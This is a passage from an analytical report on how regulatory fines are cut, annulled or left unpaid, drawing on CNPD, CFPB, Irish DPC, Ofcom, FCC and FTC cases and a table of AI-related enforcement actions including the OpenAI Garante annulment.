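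The court agreed with the CNPD about nearly everything else, including that legitimate interests did not justify the advertising and that Amazon had not informed people properly. But after the CNPD's decision, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that regulators may impose these fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. The CNPD had not properly examined whether Amazon was negligent, so the court sent the case back. The ICO, by contrast, had explicitly found British Airways negligent.

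CNPD (2026) presents the judgment as largely a success, with some justification. Amazon had complied with the order to change its practices before the court heard the case, so the order achieved its purpose even though the state could keep none of the fine. The CNPD can also reassess the case and may impose a fine again. A reasonable estimate of f for Amazon today is therefore above zero, though probably well below one.

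A company can win this way by finding one missing step in the regulator's reasoning, without showing that it obeyed the law. Under a new law, nobody knows yet which steps the courts will require. Regulators enforcing AI rules face this difficulty, and a court has already annulled a data-protection fine against OpenAI.

### When the government changes

On January 30, 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, finalized a consent order with Wise, a London-based money-transfer company. The bureau found that Wise had misled customers about fees and overcharged at least 16,000 of them. Wise agreed to pay customers about $450,000 and a fine of $2.025 million. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the bureau's acting director, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB orders remittance transfer provider to pay almost $2.5 million* (2025).

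On May 15 the bureau and Wise agreed to replace the order. Customers would still get their $450,000, but CFPB's *Wise US Inc* puts the new fine at $44,955, a cut of 98 percent. The CFPB justified the change by citing the governing statute, precedents for similar conduct and cooperation, a February presidential order, and its own withdrawal of guidance on how companies advertise the speed and cost of transfers. Those are legal reasons, but the statute and precedents were the same in January.

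Bloomberg Law's *Trump CFPB Wipes Out Most of Wise's $2 Million Civil Penalty* (2025) called the Wise settlement the latest of several that the new administration had altered or undone. The bureau also dropped lawsuits it had filed under President Biden, including one accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

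An annulment usually depends on one agency's reasoning in one case, but a change of government can lower f for every open case at once, and for some closed ones. Wise could have learned very little about its prospects in 2025 from an average over the previous ten years. A company that expects an election to bring friendlier officials may also rationally spend money on delay, even if it expects to lose in court.

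### What a reduction buys

Critics read large reductions as weakness, while agencies say that they buy speed, certainty and cooperation. Suppose an agency proposes a $10 million penalty. It has a 60 percent chance of winning in court, and the case would take four years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected penalty is worth

0.6 × $10 million / 1.1⁴ = $4.1 million

today. If the company would also spend $1.5 million on lawyers, fighting costs it about $5.6 million. A settlement of $5 million then suits both sides, even though it halves the headline. The company never had reason to fear the full $10 million, and the settlement merely made that public.

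Settling also frees staff. If an agency's lawyers can litigate three similar cases to the end and keep 80 percent of the proposed penalty in each, they secure the equivalent of 2.4 full penalties. If they can instead settle ten at 40 percent, they secure four. The rise in a, the chance that the agency acts on a breach it has detected, more than offsets the lower f.

This argument holds only while companies believe the agency would go to court if they refused. Once they know it can litigate just three cases, the other seven have a strong reason to offer less.

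One way to judge a reduction is by what the agency got in return. The FCC halved Lingo Telecom's penalty but got a binding settlement within three months. OSHA gets hazards fixed. The ICO spent 15 months on British Airways and got no admission of liability. Wise had already agreed to pay, and the published terms of the new order don't show that the bureau gained anything by reducing the penalty.

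### TikTok's $400 million

In 2024 the Biden administration sued TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, for collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. On August 21, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with complicated terms. It was one of the largest recoveries ever under the children's privacy law, and TikTok admitted no wrongdoing.

TikTok owed only $300 million immediately and would owe the other $100 million once a court lifted a 2019 consent decree against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. In that case, Musical.ly had paid $5.7 million and accepted continuing duties, some of which run through 2029. *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Judge George Wu indicated on September 18 that he would refuse to lift the decree. Three days later, he said he would not end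 it just because the Justice Department asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) went further, reporting that the judge had rejected the whole deal. The announced terms tie only the $100 million to the decree, so the $300 million may stand even if he did, but later coverage does not appear to settle this.

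Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, interprets the conditional payment in two ways. Either the government negotiated an extra $100 million if it could get TikTok released from the order, or freedom from supervision was worth $100 million to TikTok. In the second case, TikTok was willing to pay more than $30 million for each remaining year without supervision.

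The department said that settling avoided "the delay and uncertainty of protracted litigation", and that TikTok had improved its ownership, management and privacy practices since 2024. The government may also have wanted the money soon. Dawn's *US nears $400m settlement with TikTok over child privacy* (2026) relayed an ABC News report that it would fund President Trump's "beautification" projects in Washington.

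TikTok also had unusual reasons to settle. In January 2026 ByteDance had agreed to a majority American-owned joint venture to avert a ban on an app with more than 200 million American users. A company that needs the government's goodwill to stay in a market will pay to keep that goodwill, as the phone carriers did. An AI developer that didn't need it might have kept fighting the case.

### Estimating f from an agency's record

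Anyone with access to an agency's past cases can make a rough estimate.

1. Collect the cases from the last five years or so in which the agency announced a figure against a similar target under a similar law. Count withdrawn and annulled cases as zero. Leave out years so recent that many cases are still open, because quick settlements finish first and would dominate the sample.

2. Record the first and latest figures for each case. For the ICO, these are the intended fine and the penalty notice, adjusted for any appeal. OSHA makes this easy, since its public data include an initial and a current penalty for every violation, as AI Analytics explains. Some agencies, such as the FTC, usually announce no figure until they settle. For them, use the typical settlement as F and set f to 1, or the same discount will count twice.

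3. Divide the total of the latest figures by the total of the first ones. For British Airways and Marriott, that is £38.4 million out of £282 million, or 14 percent. Calculate the median ratio as well, since one huge case can swamp the total.

4. Separate targets who contest penalties from those who ignore them. In the two FCC cases over the cloned Biden voice, $7 million of the $8 million proposed survived, an impressive 88 percent. But most of that is Steve Kramer's $6 million, which survived intact because he never contested it and which he has refused to pay. A high f can sit beside a c close to zero.

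5. Adjust for what has changed or still could. A new fining policy or a new government may make the old ratios useless, and sums that depend on a future event need a probability. If TikTok's decree has a one-in-ten chance of ending early and the rest of the deal holds, the $400 million is worth $310 million. With only a handful of comparable cases, a range such as 0.1 to 0.5 is more honest than a single number.

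## How much of what agencies impose is ever paid

The FCC's $6 million penalty against Steve Kramer was not reduced during the agency's process, but he still hasn't paid it. The collection factor, c, is the share of imposed penalties that is paid. Agencies have the figures needed to calculate it, but few publish both what they have billed and what they have received. Press reports tend to lump together fines that a target has refused to pay and fines that are not yet due.

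### Ireland's €4 billion

Meta, TikTok and other large technology companies run their European businesses from Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles many of the biggest European privacy cases. The DPC's *Fines* table, last updated on April 20, 2026, lists 35 fines since 2020, worth €4.04 billion in all. The DPC has collected 21 of them, worth about €20 million, which is 60 percent of the fines and 0.5 percent of their total value.

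| Size of fine | Fines | Total value | Number collected | Value collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above €1 million | 12 | €4,034.5m | 1 (8%) | €17.0m (0.4%) |
| Below €1 million | 23 | €3.8m | 20 (87%) | €3.1m (82%) |
| All | 35 | €4,038.3m | 21 (60%) | €20.1m (0.5%) |

The DPC imposed most of the small fines on Irish bodies such as universities, county councils and a credit union that owed €5,000. One large fine, €17 million against Meta in 2022, accounts for 85 percent of the money the DPC has collected. The other 11 large fines are under appeal.

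Under Irish law, a fine from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is not payable until a court confirms it. If the target doesn't appeal, the DPC must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. If the target does appeal, the DPC cannot collect anything until the appeal ends. Once a court has confirmed the fine, the DPC sends a payment notice and the target has 28 days to pay. Meta is therefore not yet required to pay the €1.2 billion that the DPC fined it in 2023. In January 2026 the DPC said that none of its fines were uncollectable, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*. It added that many of them depended on a WhatsApp case then before the EU's Court of Justice.

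A fair collection rate leaves out money that isn't payable yet:

c = paid ÷ (paid + due but unpaid)

The Irish table contains no fine that a court has confirmed and the target has failed to pay, so by this measure c is 100 percent. The evidence for that figure is thin, because only one fine above €1 million has got far enough to test it. It is still a much better guide than the 0.5 percent to what Meta should expect, because a company with its European headquarters in Dublin has assets that an Irish court can reach. If a judge cuts or annuls the fine, that loss is counted in f, the share of the announced sum that survives, rather than in c.

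The appeals certainly delay payment. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021, and the appeal was still open in April 2026. If WhatsApp pays the whole sum after five years, without interest, and could have earned 10 percent a year on the money, the fine costs it about €140 million in 2021 terms. If the court also halves the fine, the cost drops to about €70 million, less than a third of the original fine, even though the DPC collects the full reduced amount.

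Another common mistake is to divide the money received in a year by the fines imposed that year. The Irish Times reported that the DPC levied €652 million in 2024, "of which" €582,500 had been paid. But €582,500 is exactly the sum of three fines from 2022 and 2023, on Centric Health, the Department of Health and a care-home company. The newspaper had apparently matched 2024's receipts with 2024's fines. It also reported that less than 10 percent of the €785,000 imposed in 2020 had been paid, yet the DPC's table lists all six of that year's fines as collected. Following each fine from a given year until it closes avoids this mistake.

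### Two collection rates at one regulator

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is among the best or worst collectors in Europe, depending on whom it fines. Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) record £47.2 million of penalties issued in the year to March 2026 and £47.1 million collected. Some of a year's receipts may come from earlier fines, so it's safer to pool two years. Over two years, Ofcom issued £81.9 million and collected £80 million, or 98 percent. Postal and telecoms companies paid 97 percent of the money collected in the latest year. They have British assets and need to stay on good terms with Ofcom.

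The Online Safety Act requires websites to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these rules up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the spring of 2026, Hoddinott and Storey reported for the radio station LBC, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, that Ofcom had imposed about £3 million in fines under the Act and received £55,000, all from one "nudification" service.

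That is under 2 percent, but Ofcom's head of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, said that the deadline for two of the six penalties hadn't passed and that two more were interim penalties in wider investigations. A fairer measure excludes those four, leaving the £55,000 paid and an overdue £1.05 million penalty against AVS Group, which runs pornography sites. On that measure, c was about 5 percent.

For months Ofcom would not release newer figures. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated April 8, Ofcom refused to say how many providers had paid, because the Communications Act bars it from disclosing information about particular businesses. It refused again in June when someone asked only for the total. In August it disclosed that it had imposed £6.1 million in fines between April 2025 and June 2026 on nine companies that were based overseas or didn't state their location, but it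 still withheld how much they had paid.

*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), an October letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000. That is 18 percent of the providers and less than 2 percent of the money, although some of the fines may not have been due. Ofcom's accounts show £1.1 million received under the heading "Online Safety", but this is far more than providers had paid under the Act even by October, so it probably includes fines under older rules for video-sharing platforms.

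Recovering a fine from a company with British assets is fairly simple, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). Ofcom gets a court judgment for the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the company's property. If the company has no British assets, Ofcom has to find people and property abroad, and a foreign court may not recognize the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals little about them.

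Ofcom had also made little effort to collect its Online Safety Act fines. On July 9, 2026, it confirmed that it had not started court proceedings to recover any of them and had no written policy on doing so. Less than two weeks later, it announced that it had begun work on pursuing every overdue debt. The 2 percent figure therefore reflects a regulator's first year of enforcement against small foreign websites. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and the record in post and telecoms supports this.

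The law lets Ofcom ask a court to block a site in the UK only while the site is still breaking the rules, so Ofcom cannot use the threat of a block to collect a fine. AVS brought in proper age checks but had still not paid its fine by the spring. A foreign pornography site can therefore ignore the rules until Ofcom fines it, then comply, keep what it earned in the meantime and leave the fine unpaid. Griffiths has asked the Lords committee to consider letting Ofcom seek a block for non-payment alone.

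### 4chan's refusal

4chan, an American message board, has neither complied nor paid. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to hand over a risk assessment and details of its revenue, and added daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated hamster when Ofcom renewed its demand for payment.

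4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025 to stop it from applying the Online Safety Act to them. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on September 15, 2026, because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign government, is immune from it. He wrote that the forums wanted to use the courts as a "sword against Ofcom" and not as a shield.

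The shield may be all 4chan needs. Neither company has any presence in Britain, so Ofcom would most likely have to ask an American court to enforce the fines. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. These passing remarks don't settle the question, but they would discourage any lawyer Ofcom asked to bring the case.

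Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a House of Commons committee on October 20 that if foreign courts obstructed collection, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne called this an admission of defeat, which slightly overstates a conditional remark. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays the political website Guido Fawkes's account of the same hearing. Of the nine providers that hadn't paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were operating as before.

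Byrne says that 4chan has already accounted for being blocked in Britain. If so, neither of Ofcom's two main threats deters it. Few companies are in that position. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four have refused, all of them his clients. Clearview AI, the American face-recognition company, has also held out against European privacy fines from abroad. Being abroad gives much less protection to a company that wants European customers, staff or bank accounts.

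Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators that target their speech. If either passed, a regulator like Ofcom that fined an American website would risk being sued as well as collecting nothing.

### The FCC's $6,790

In 2019 The Wall Street Journal obtained records showing that the FCC had ordered $208.4 million in penalties since 2015 for robocalls and other telemarketing offenses. It had collected $6,790, or about 0.003 percent. The FTC, which also polices telemarketing, had collected $121 million of the roughly $1.5 billion it had ordered since 2004, or 8 percent.

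Gizmodo's *FCC Reportedly Collected Only 0.003% of Robocall Fines Since 2015* reasonably argues that if robocallers all had no money, the FTC would have collected almost nothing too. But the FCC and FTC figures describe different targets. Kelley Drye's *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues*, a law firm's response to the Journal, explains that companies holding FCC licenses tend to settle early, often before the agency has formally accused them of anything. The Journal's total covered forfeiture orders, so it mostly left out the targets most likely to pay. More than half of that total came from a single $120 million order against a man whose company had made more than 96 million spoofed calls.

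Kelley Drye also thinks the FCC very likely knew it could not collect the fines. The law requires the agency to consider a violator's ability to pay, but in the robocall cases the FCC decided that the gravity of the offense mattered more. It fined small firms and individuals millions of dollars after they had said, probably truthfully, that they didn't have the money. Kelley Drye suggests the agency wanted to send a message, set a precedent or drive the offenders out of business.

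Newer official figures are no better. The FCC's annual *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) states that in 2024 neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any penalties or criminal fines under the robocall and caller-ID law. The FCC had referred ten forfeiture orders under that law to the Justice Department since 2018. The last was the order against Kramer, which it referred on December 3, 2024, about two months after issuing it. The FCC had told reporters that it would refer an unpaid fine promptly, and it did, so the delay since then is the Justice Department's.

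The department pursues few of these cases. Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that it actively pursued two of the nine that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Often it couldn't find the people concerned or gave priority to other cases. On that record, a robocaller whose case reaches the department has roughly a one-in-five chance of facing a collection suit, and one who is sued may still be unable to pay.

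The same briefing says that the department "recovered" a $9.9 million penalty in 2024, apparently in the Scott Rhodes case. Since the FCC reported no money collected that year, "recovered" probably refers to the judgment. In another 2024 case, a company that had helped to route billions of illegal calls agreed to a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it. Both look like successes in a list of penalties, but neither appears to have brought in any money that year.

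The FTC's telemarketing collections since it set up the Do Not Call registry now total nearly $400 million, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the agency's latest report to Congress (2026). If that counts the same things as the Journal's $121 million, the FTC has collected more than twice as much since 2019 as in the fifteen years before. Without a current total for what the FTC ordered, nobody can calculate the share it has collected.

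### The collection gap

Weak collection extends beyond telephone scams. In 2011 the legal scholars Ezra Ross and Martin Pritikin published a long study in the Yale Law & Policy Review of what they called the collection gap. Callahan picks out the worst numbers in *Uncollected Fines Undermine Regulation*, a summary for the think tank Demos. The federal Office of Surface Mining collected 5 percent of its penalties in the years they studied. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, did far better but still collected no more than about half of what violators owed under settlements. Uncollected criminal debt owed to the federal government grew from $5 billion in 1995 to more than $35 billion in 2006, while the amount collected each year stagnated.

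These figures are old, and the last one exaggerates the problem. Debts that nobody can pay stay on the books, so the total grows every year even if officials collect everything they can. The half-collected settlements are more troubling, because a company that settles has agreed to the sum. Callahan takes them as a reason to doubt headlines such as Goldman Sachs's $550 million settlement with the SEC in 2010, but a rich bank that must keep dealing with the SEC is among the targets least likely to default.

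Ross and Pritikin blame much of the shortfall in collections on incentives. Enforcement lawyers have good reason to win large penalties but little reason to collect them. Collection units are understaffed, some regulators are too close to the industries they oversee, and each office can blame another for unpaid penalties. Ross and Pritikin's proposed remedies include counting collections in officials' performance reviews and handing some debts to private collectors.

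Andrew Friedman, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, answered them in the same journal with *The "Collection Gap" Explained*. He agrees that the government puts little effort into collecting but thinks this is largely sensible, because prosecutors exist mainly to prosecute and because news of a charge or a large penalty deters people, while successful collections are rarely reported. Private parties also recover much of the money. After the collapse of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund, for example, a trustee sued investors to recover money for the victims. A government collection rate leaves out these private recoveries, so it can understate what the wrongdoer lost.

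Friedman's most useful recommendation is to limit more penalties to what the target can afford, and to discuss that amount earlier and more frankly. A court ordered Madoff to forfeit $170 billion, although everyone involved knew he would never pay it. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, instead received a restitution order limited to the assets he actually had, and about $45 million went into a fund for victims. When the shipping company Horizon Lines showed that a $45 million antitrust fine would push it into default on its debts, the Justice Department agreed to cut the fine to $15 million.

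Smaller orders would raise the share of penalties collected but would do little for deterrence. A fraudster with $2 million loses the same $2 million whether a court orders him to pay that or $100 million. He would be deterred more by the prospect of an investigator finding the $1.5 million he moved to his brother's company. Ross and Pritikin are strongest on this point, since officials whose careers don't depend on collecting have little reason to look for hidden money.

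The disagreement is therefore about how much of the unpaid money could have been collected with more effort. Recent evidence partly supports each side but doesn't settle the question. Ofcom and the DPC both hand the money they collect to the government, yet Ofcom collects nearly everything from telecoms companies and the DPC has collected every fine that became payable. Officials evidently don't need a share of the proceeds to collect from targets who can pay and are within reach. But the Justice Department pursues only two referrals in nine, so it cannot know how much the rest would have produced.

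Friedman also suggests that the government may gain more from announcing huge, uncollectable penalties than from trying to collect them, because the announcement hurts a public company's share price and credit rating whether or not it pays. That is plausible for public companies, but they mostly pay anyway. Those who don't pay are generally individuals, fraudsters and failed firms with no share price to protect. Huge penalties can deter them only until they learn how rarely the government collects.

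He adds that Congress would probably fund more collection work if agencies could show that it paid for itself. That standard is too strict for an agency that cares about deterrence, because even a collection suit that loses money shows other robocallers that ignoring a penalty no longer works.

### Targets with nothing to lose

Steven Shavell, the economist who wrote the survey of enforcement theory with Polinsky, gave the problem of the penniless wrongdoer its standard analysis in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose someone can spend x on precautions. The more he spends, the lower the probability p(x) that he causes a harm of size h, for which the law makes him pay. If he has assets of y, he can lose no more than y, so he picks the x that makes this total smallest:

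x + p(x) × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and his assets, y. If his assets cover the harm, he bears its full cost and takes the right amount of care. Otherwise, he acts as though the harm were only as large as his assets.

For example, a developer could release a system that has a 10 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage. Tests costing $200,000 would cut the chance to 2 percent, which reduces the expected damage by $800,000, so the developer ought to run them. A large company that would have to pay for the damage will run them. A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the tests save it only 8 percent of $1 million, or $80,000, and it skips them. Only a developer with more than $2.5 million to lose would save money by testing. Raising the fine from $10 million to $100 million would not lead a developer with less than that to run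 the tests.

Shavell found that a rule based on fault works somewhat better than strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careful. If the regulator fines only developers that skipped the tests, running them eliminates the risk of a fine instead of just reducing it. Under this rule, skipping the tests costs a developer 10 percent of its assets on average, so any developer with more than $2 million will run them, but the start-up with $1 million will still skip them. A poor developer also has little reason to buy insurance, since the premium would mostly cover losses it would never have to bear.

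In the model the wrongdoer's assets are fixed, but in practice he can reduce them on purpose. He can take profits out as they arrive, put each venture into a separate company and abandon a company when it is penalized. Of the orders the FCC has referred for collection, one names two men and seven businesses, including one in the Cayman Islands, and another names ten companies. Collectors have to work out which of them still exist and which ever held any money. Shareholders don't normally owe a company's debts, so an agency that fines only the company can end up with a claim on a company that has no assets. The FCC often names the owners as well, but that helps only if someone then pursues them.

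Another remedy is to require the money in advance. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, now before Congress, would make phone companies post a bond before they could do business. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could push them and their insurers to do more to keep scam calls off the network. In the testing example, a $3 million bond would put the start-up above the threshold, because it would then have that much to lose. Bonds suit businesses that need permission to operate. The requirement would have covered Lingo Telecom, which carried Kramer's calls, but not Kramer himself.

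## What has been paid in AI cases

Regulators have finished only a few AI cases, and the targets have paid little. The table covers thirteen companies and people, excluding Steve Kramer and Lingo Telecom. "Suspended" means a court entered judgment for the full sum but the agency agreed not to collect all of it. "Agreed" means the target accepted the sum in a settlement, which usually leads to payment.

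| Target and agency | Conduct | Announced sum | Outcome | Money received | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech (Ofcom, UK) | "Undressing" site without age checks | £55,000 | Paid | £55,000 | November 2025 |
| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, US) | False claims to invest with AI | $400,000 | Settled | $400,000 agreed | March 2024 |
| DoNotPay (FTC, US) | Untested claims for a "robot lawyer" | $193,000 | Settled | $193,000 agreed | Early 2025 |
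| Automators AI (FTC) | False earnings claims for AI-powered online shops | $21.8m | Partly suspended | Assets worth "millions" | 2024 |
| Ascend Ecom (FTC) | Same | $25m | Partly suspended | Bank accounts and houses, value not stated | June 2025 |
| Click Profit (FTC) | Same | $13.6m and $7.3m | Partly suspended | Cash and property, total not stated | August 2025 |
| FBA Machine (FTC) | Same | $15.7m | Settled | Not known | 2025 |
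| Air AI (FTC) | False earnings and refund claims | $18m | Largely suspended | $50,000 agreed | March 2026 |
| Rytr (FTC) | Tool that could write fake reviews | None | Set aside | None | December 2025 |
| OpenAI (Garante, Italy) | Privacy failings around ChatGPT's launch | €15m | Annulled | None | March 2026 |
| Clearview AI (four EU regulators and the UK's) | Collecting faces from the web | About €100m | Ignored in the EU, under appeal in the UK | None | October 2026 hearing |
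| Anthony Rotondo (eSafety Commissioner, Australia) | Posting deepfake pornography | A$343,500 | Court order | Not known | September 2025 |

### Judgments that are not fines

The FTC's large figures in these cases are estimates of what customers lost. Headlines often call them fines, but a fine is meant to punish, and its size usually reflects how bad the conduct was.

Automators AI, Ascend Ecom, Click Profit and FBA Machine all charged people to open shops on sites such as Amazon, and told them that AI would help the shops earn a steady income. Ascend's customers paid tens of thousands of dollars each. The FTC alleged that most of Automators AI's clients lost significant amounts of money, and that Amazon and Walmart routinely suspended or closed the shops it ran for them.

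The FTC accused Ascend of taking at least $25 million from its customers, and the judgment against Ascend is for $25 million. The Click Profit judgment also matches the alleged consumer loss. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025), both sides accept, for the purpose of one clause only, that $13,625,783 "represents the consumer injury alleged in the Complaint". The FTC can spend what it collects on refunds, and anything left over goes to the Treasury.

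Refunds deter less than fines of the same size. A seller who takes $25 million and refunds all of it loses only his time, his legal fees and, under these orders, the right to sell business opportunities again. If the FTC catches one seller in five, the average seller can expect to give back $5 million and keep $20 million, even if those caught pay their judgments in full. The FTC also accused these sellers of breaking a rule on what sellers of business opportunities must disclose, so civil penalties on top of refunds were possible in principle, but they would have been pointless against people who couldn't repay their customers.

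The rule also let the FTC sue for refunds directly, which it may not be able to do when someone sells a useless AI product that isn't a "business opportunity".

### How a suspended judgment works

William Holton was one of the four men the FTC sued over Click Profit. In August 2025, the court entered a $13.6 million judgment against him and his company. He had to pay $15,000 within seven days, from money his lawyer already held for that purpose, and give up his interest in the companies' assets and a 2020 Ford F-150 with an outstanding loan. The order suspended the rest of the judgment once he had done so.

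The $15,000 is about 0.1 percent of the judgment. Holton shares the debt with the other defendants, though, and the FTC can collect from any of them until it has the whole sum. The FTC announced a second judgment, for $7.3 million, against another of the four, Jason Masri. The two judgments seem to overlap, because Holton's order makes him jointly liable with Masri to the extent that Masri's order provides. Adding them to get $20.9 million probably counts some of the same losses twice.

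The FTC agreed to the suspension because Holton and his company had submitted sworn statements of what they owned. If the FTC later persuades the court that either of them hid an asset or misstated its value, that defendant owes the full $13.6 million at once, minus what has been paid and plus interest from the date of the order. Bankruptcy would probably not wipe out the debt, because the order treats the FTC's allegations as proven in a bankruptcy case.

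This threat is weaker than it looks because the FTC's orders bring back only the original sum. Under Polinsky's auditing rule, the penalty for falsely claiming poverty should be the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. A man who owes $13.6 million and has hidden $1 million loses the million if he confesses. If he lies and the FTC finds out, he loses the same million and owes a further sum that he can't pay. Being caught is worse for him than confessing only because the debt would follow him for years and because a false sworn statement is a crime.

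### What the defendants gave up

The FTC's *Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) in the Ascend case required the owners, William Basta and Jeremy Leung, to give up accounts at nine or more banks, brokers and payment companies, including a Crypto.com account and one belonging to Bunnie Management Fzco. Basta also had to dispose of a house in Seminole, Florida, and both men had to help sell another in Venice, California.

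The order puts no value on these assets. Basta could let a lender foreclose on the Florida house instead of selling it, which suggests that some or all of the price would go to paying off a mortgage. The court had also appointed a receiver, an outside manager who takes control of a company and sells what it owns, and the receiver's expenses are paid before customers get anything. The receiver had to file an account of the total within 180 days. That account is the place to find the real figure for Ascend, since the FTC's announcement gives only the $25 million.

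Only the two owners had the rest of their debt suspended. Ascend's companies still owe the full $25 million, but that debt has little practical effect because the receiver's job includes winding up what is left of them.

The FTC did better against Automators AI. The surrendered bank accounts, cryptocurrency and other assets were together worth "millions of dollars", out of a $21.8 million judgment. If "millions" means at least $2 million, the FTC recovered at least 9 percent of the judgment.

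The FTC alleged that, since at least February 2023, Air AI had misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The judgment against its operators is for $18 million, of which they must pay $50,000, or 0.3 percent.

Timing may explain part of the difference. In the Click Profit case, a court halted the business and put a receiver in charge soon after the FTC filed its complaint in March 2025, and the defendants' assets were frozen within weeks. Ascend and Automators AI also had receivers. The FTC's announcement about Air AI mentions neither a receiver nor a freeze. It is equally possible that Air AI's operators had spent the money long before the FTC acted.

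Suspended judgments also distort collection rates. A fair measure of c, the collection rate, counts only money that is due. Air AI's rate will therefore reach 100 percent once its operators pay $50,000, since the other $17.95 million isn't due unless they lied about their finances. The suspended amount should instead be reflected in f, the share of the announced sum that remains due, which is 0.003 for Air AI.

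### Smaller sums that targets accepted

The clearest payments in the table are small. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had falsely claimed to use AI in their work. Delphia agreed to pay a civil penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions agreed to pay $175,000. Neither penalty was suspended. Both firms were registered with the SEC, so they had reason to stay on good terms with it.

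DoNotPay, an app that advertised itself as a robot lawyer, agreed to pay the FTC $193,000. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's order against Rytr required no payment, but Rytr had to stop offering a tool for writing reviews. The FTC withdrew that order a year later.

Itai Tech, the "nudification" service that paid Ofcom £55,000, ran a website that used AI to turn photographs of clothed people into nude pictures. Ofcom fined it £50,000 for failing to keep children off the site with proper age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. Neither fine was for harm to the people whose pictures the site altered. Ofcom applied existing rules, as the FCC did when it punished Kramer for false caller ID.

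Australia has come closer to punishing the harm itself. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women, in a case brought by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator. It is not publicly known whether he has paid, and an individual may well lack the assets to pay a sum that large.

### OpenAI and the one-stop-shop rule

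Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had explained its use of data poorly to users, had no way of checking their ages, and had failed to report a March 2023 data breach that let some users see the titles of other people's chats. It also penalized OpenAI for not running a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered when it lifted its 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

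The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a Rome court of first instance, annulled all of this on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It based its decision on only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was that Italy no longer had the power to decide the case.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company whose use of personal data affects people in several EU countries normally deals with one regulator, the "lead authority" in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. It doesn't apply to a company with no EU establishment, so each country's regulator can act against that company separately.

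OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Garante was entitled to open its case. On February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante formally began proceedings, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante continued the case and imposed the fine almost nine months later.

The regulation has no explicit rule for when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under that opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. The opinion isn't binding, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide.

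The Garante answered that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the breaches that had ended by February 2024. The court disagreed because the opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches, which implies that it can arise with others. The court also reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before deciding who had jurisdiction over it. The other national regulators that had opened cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

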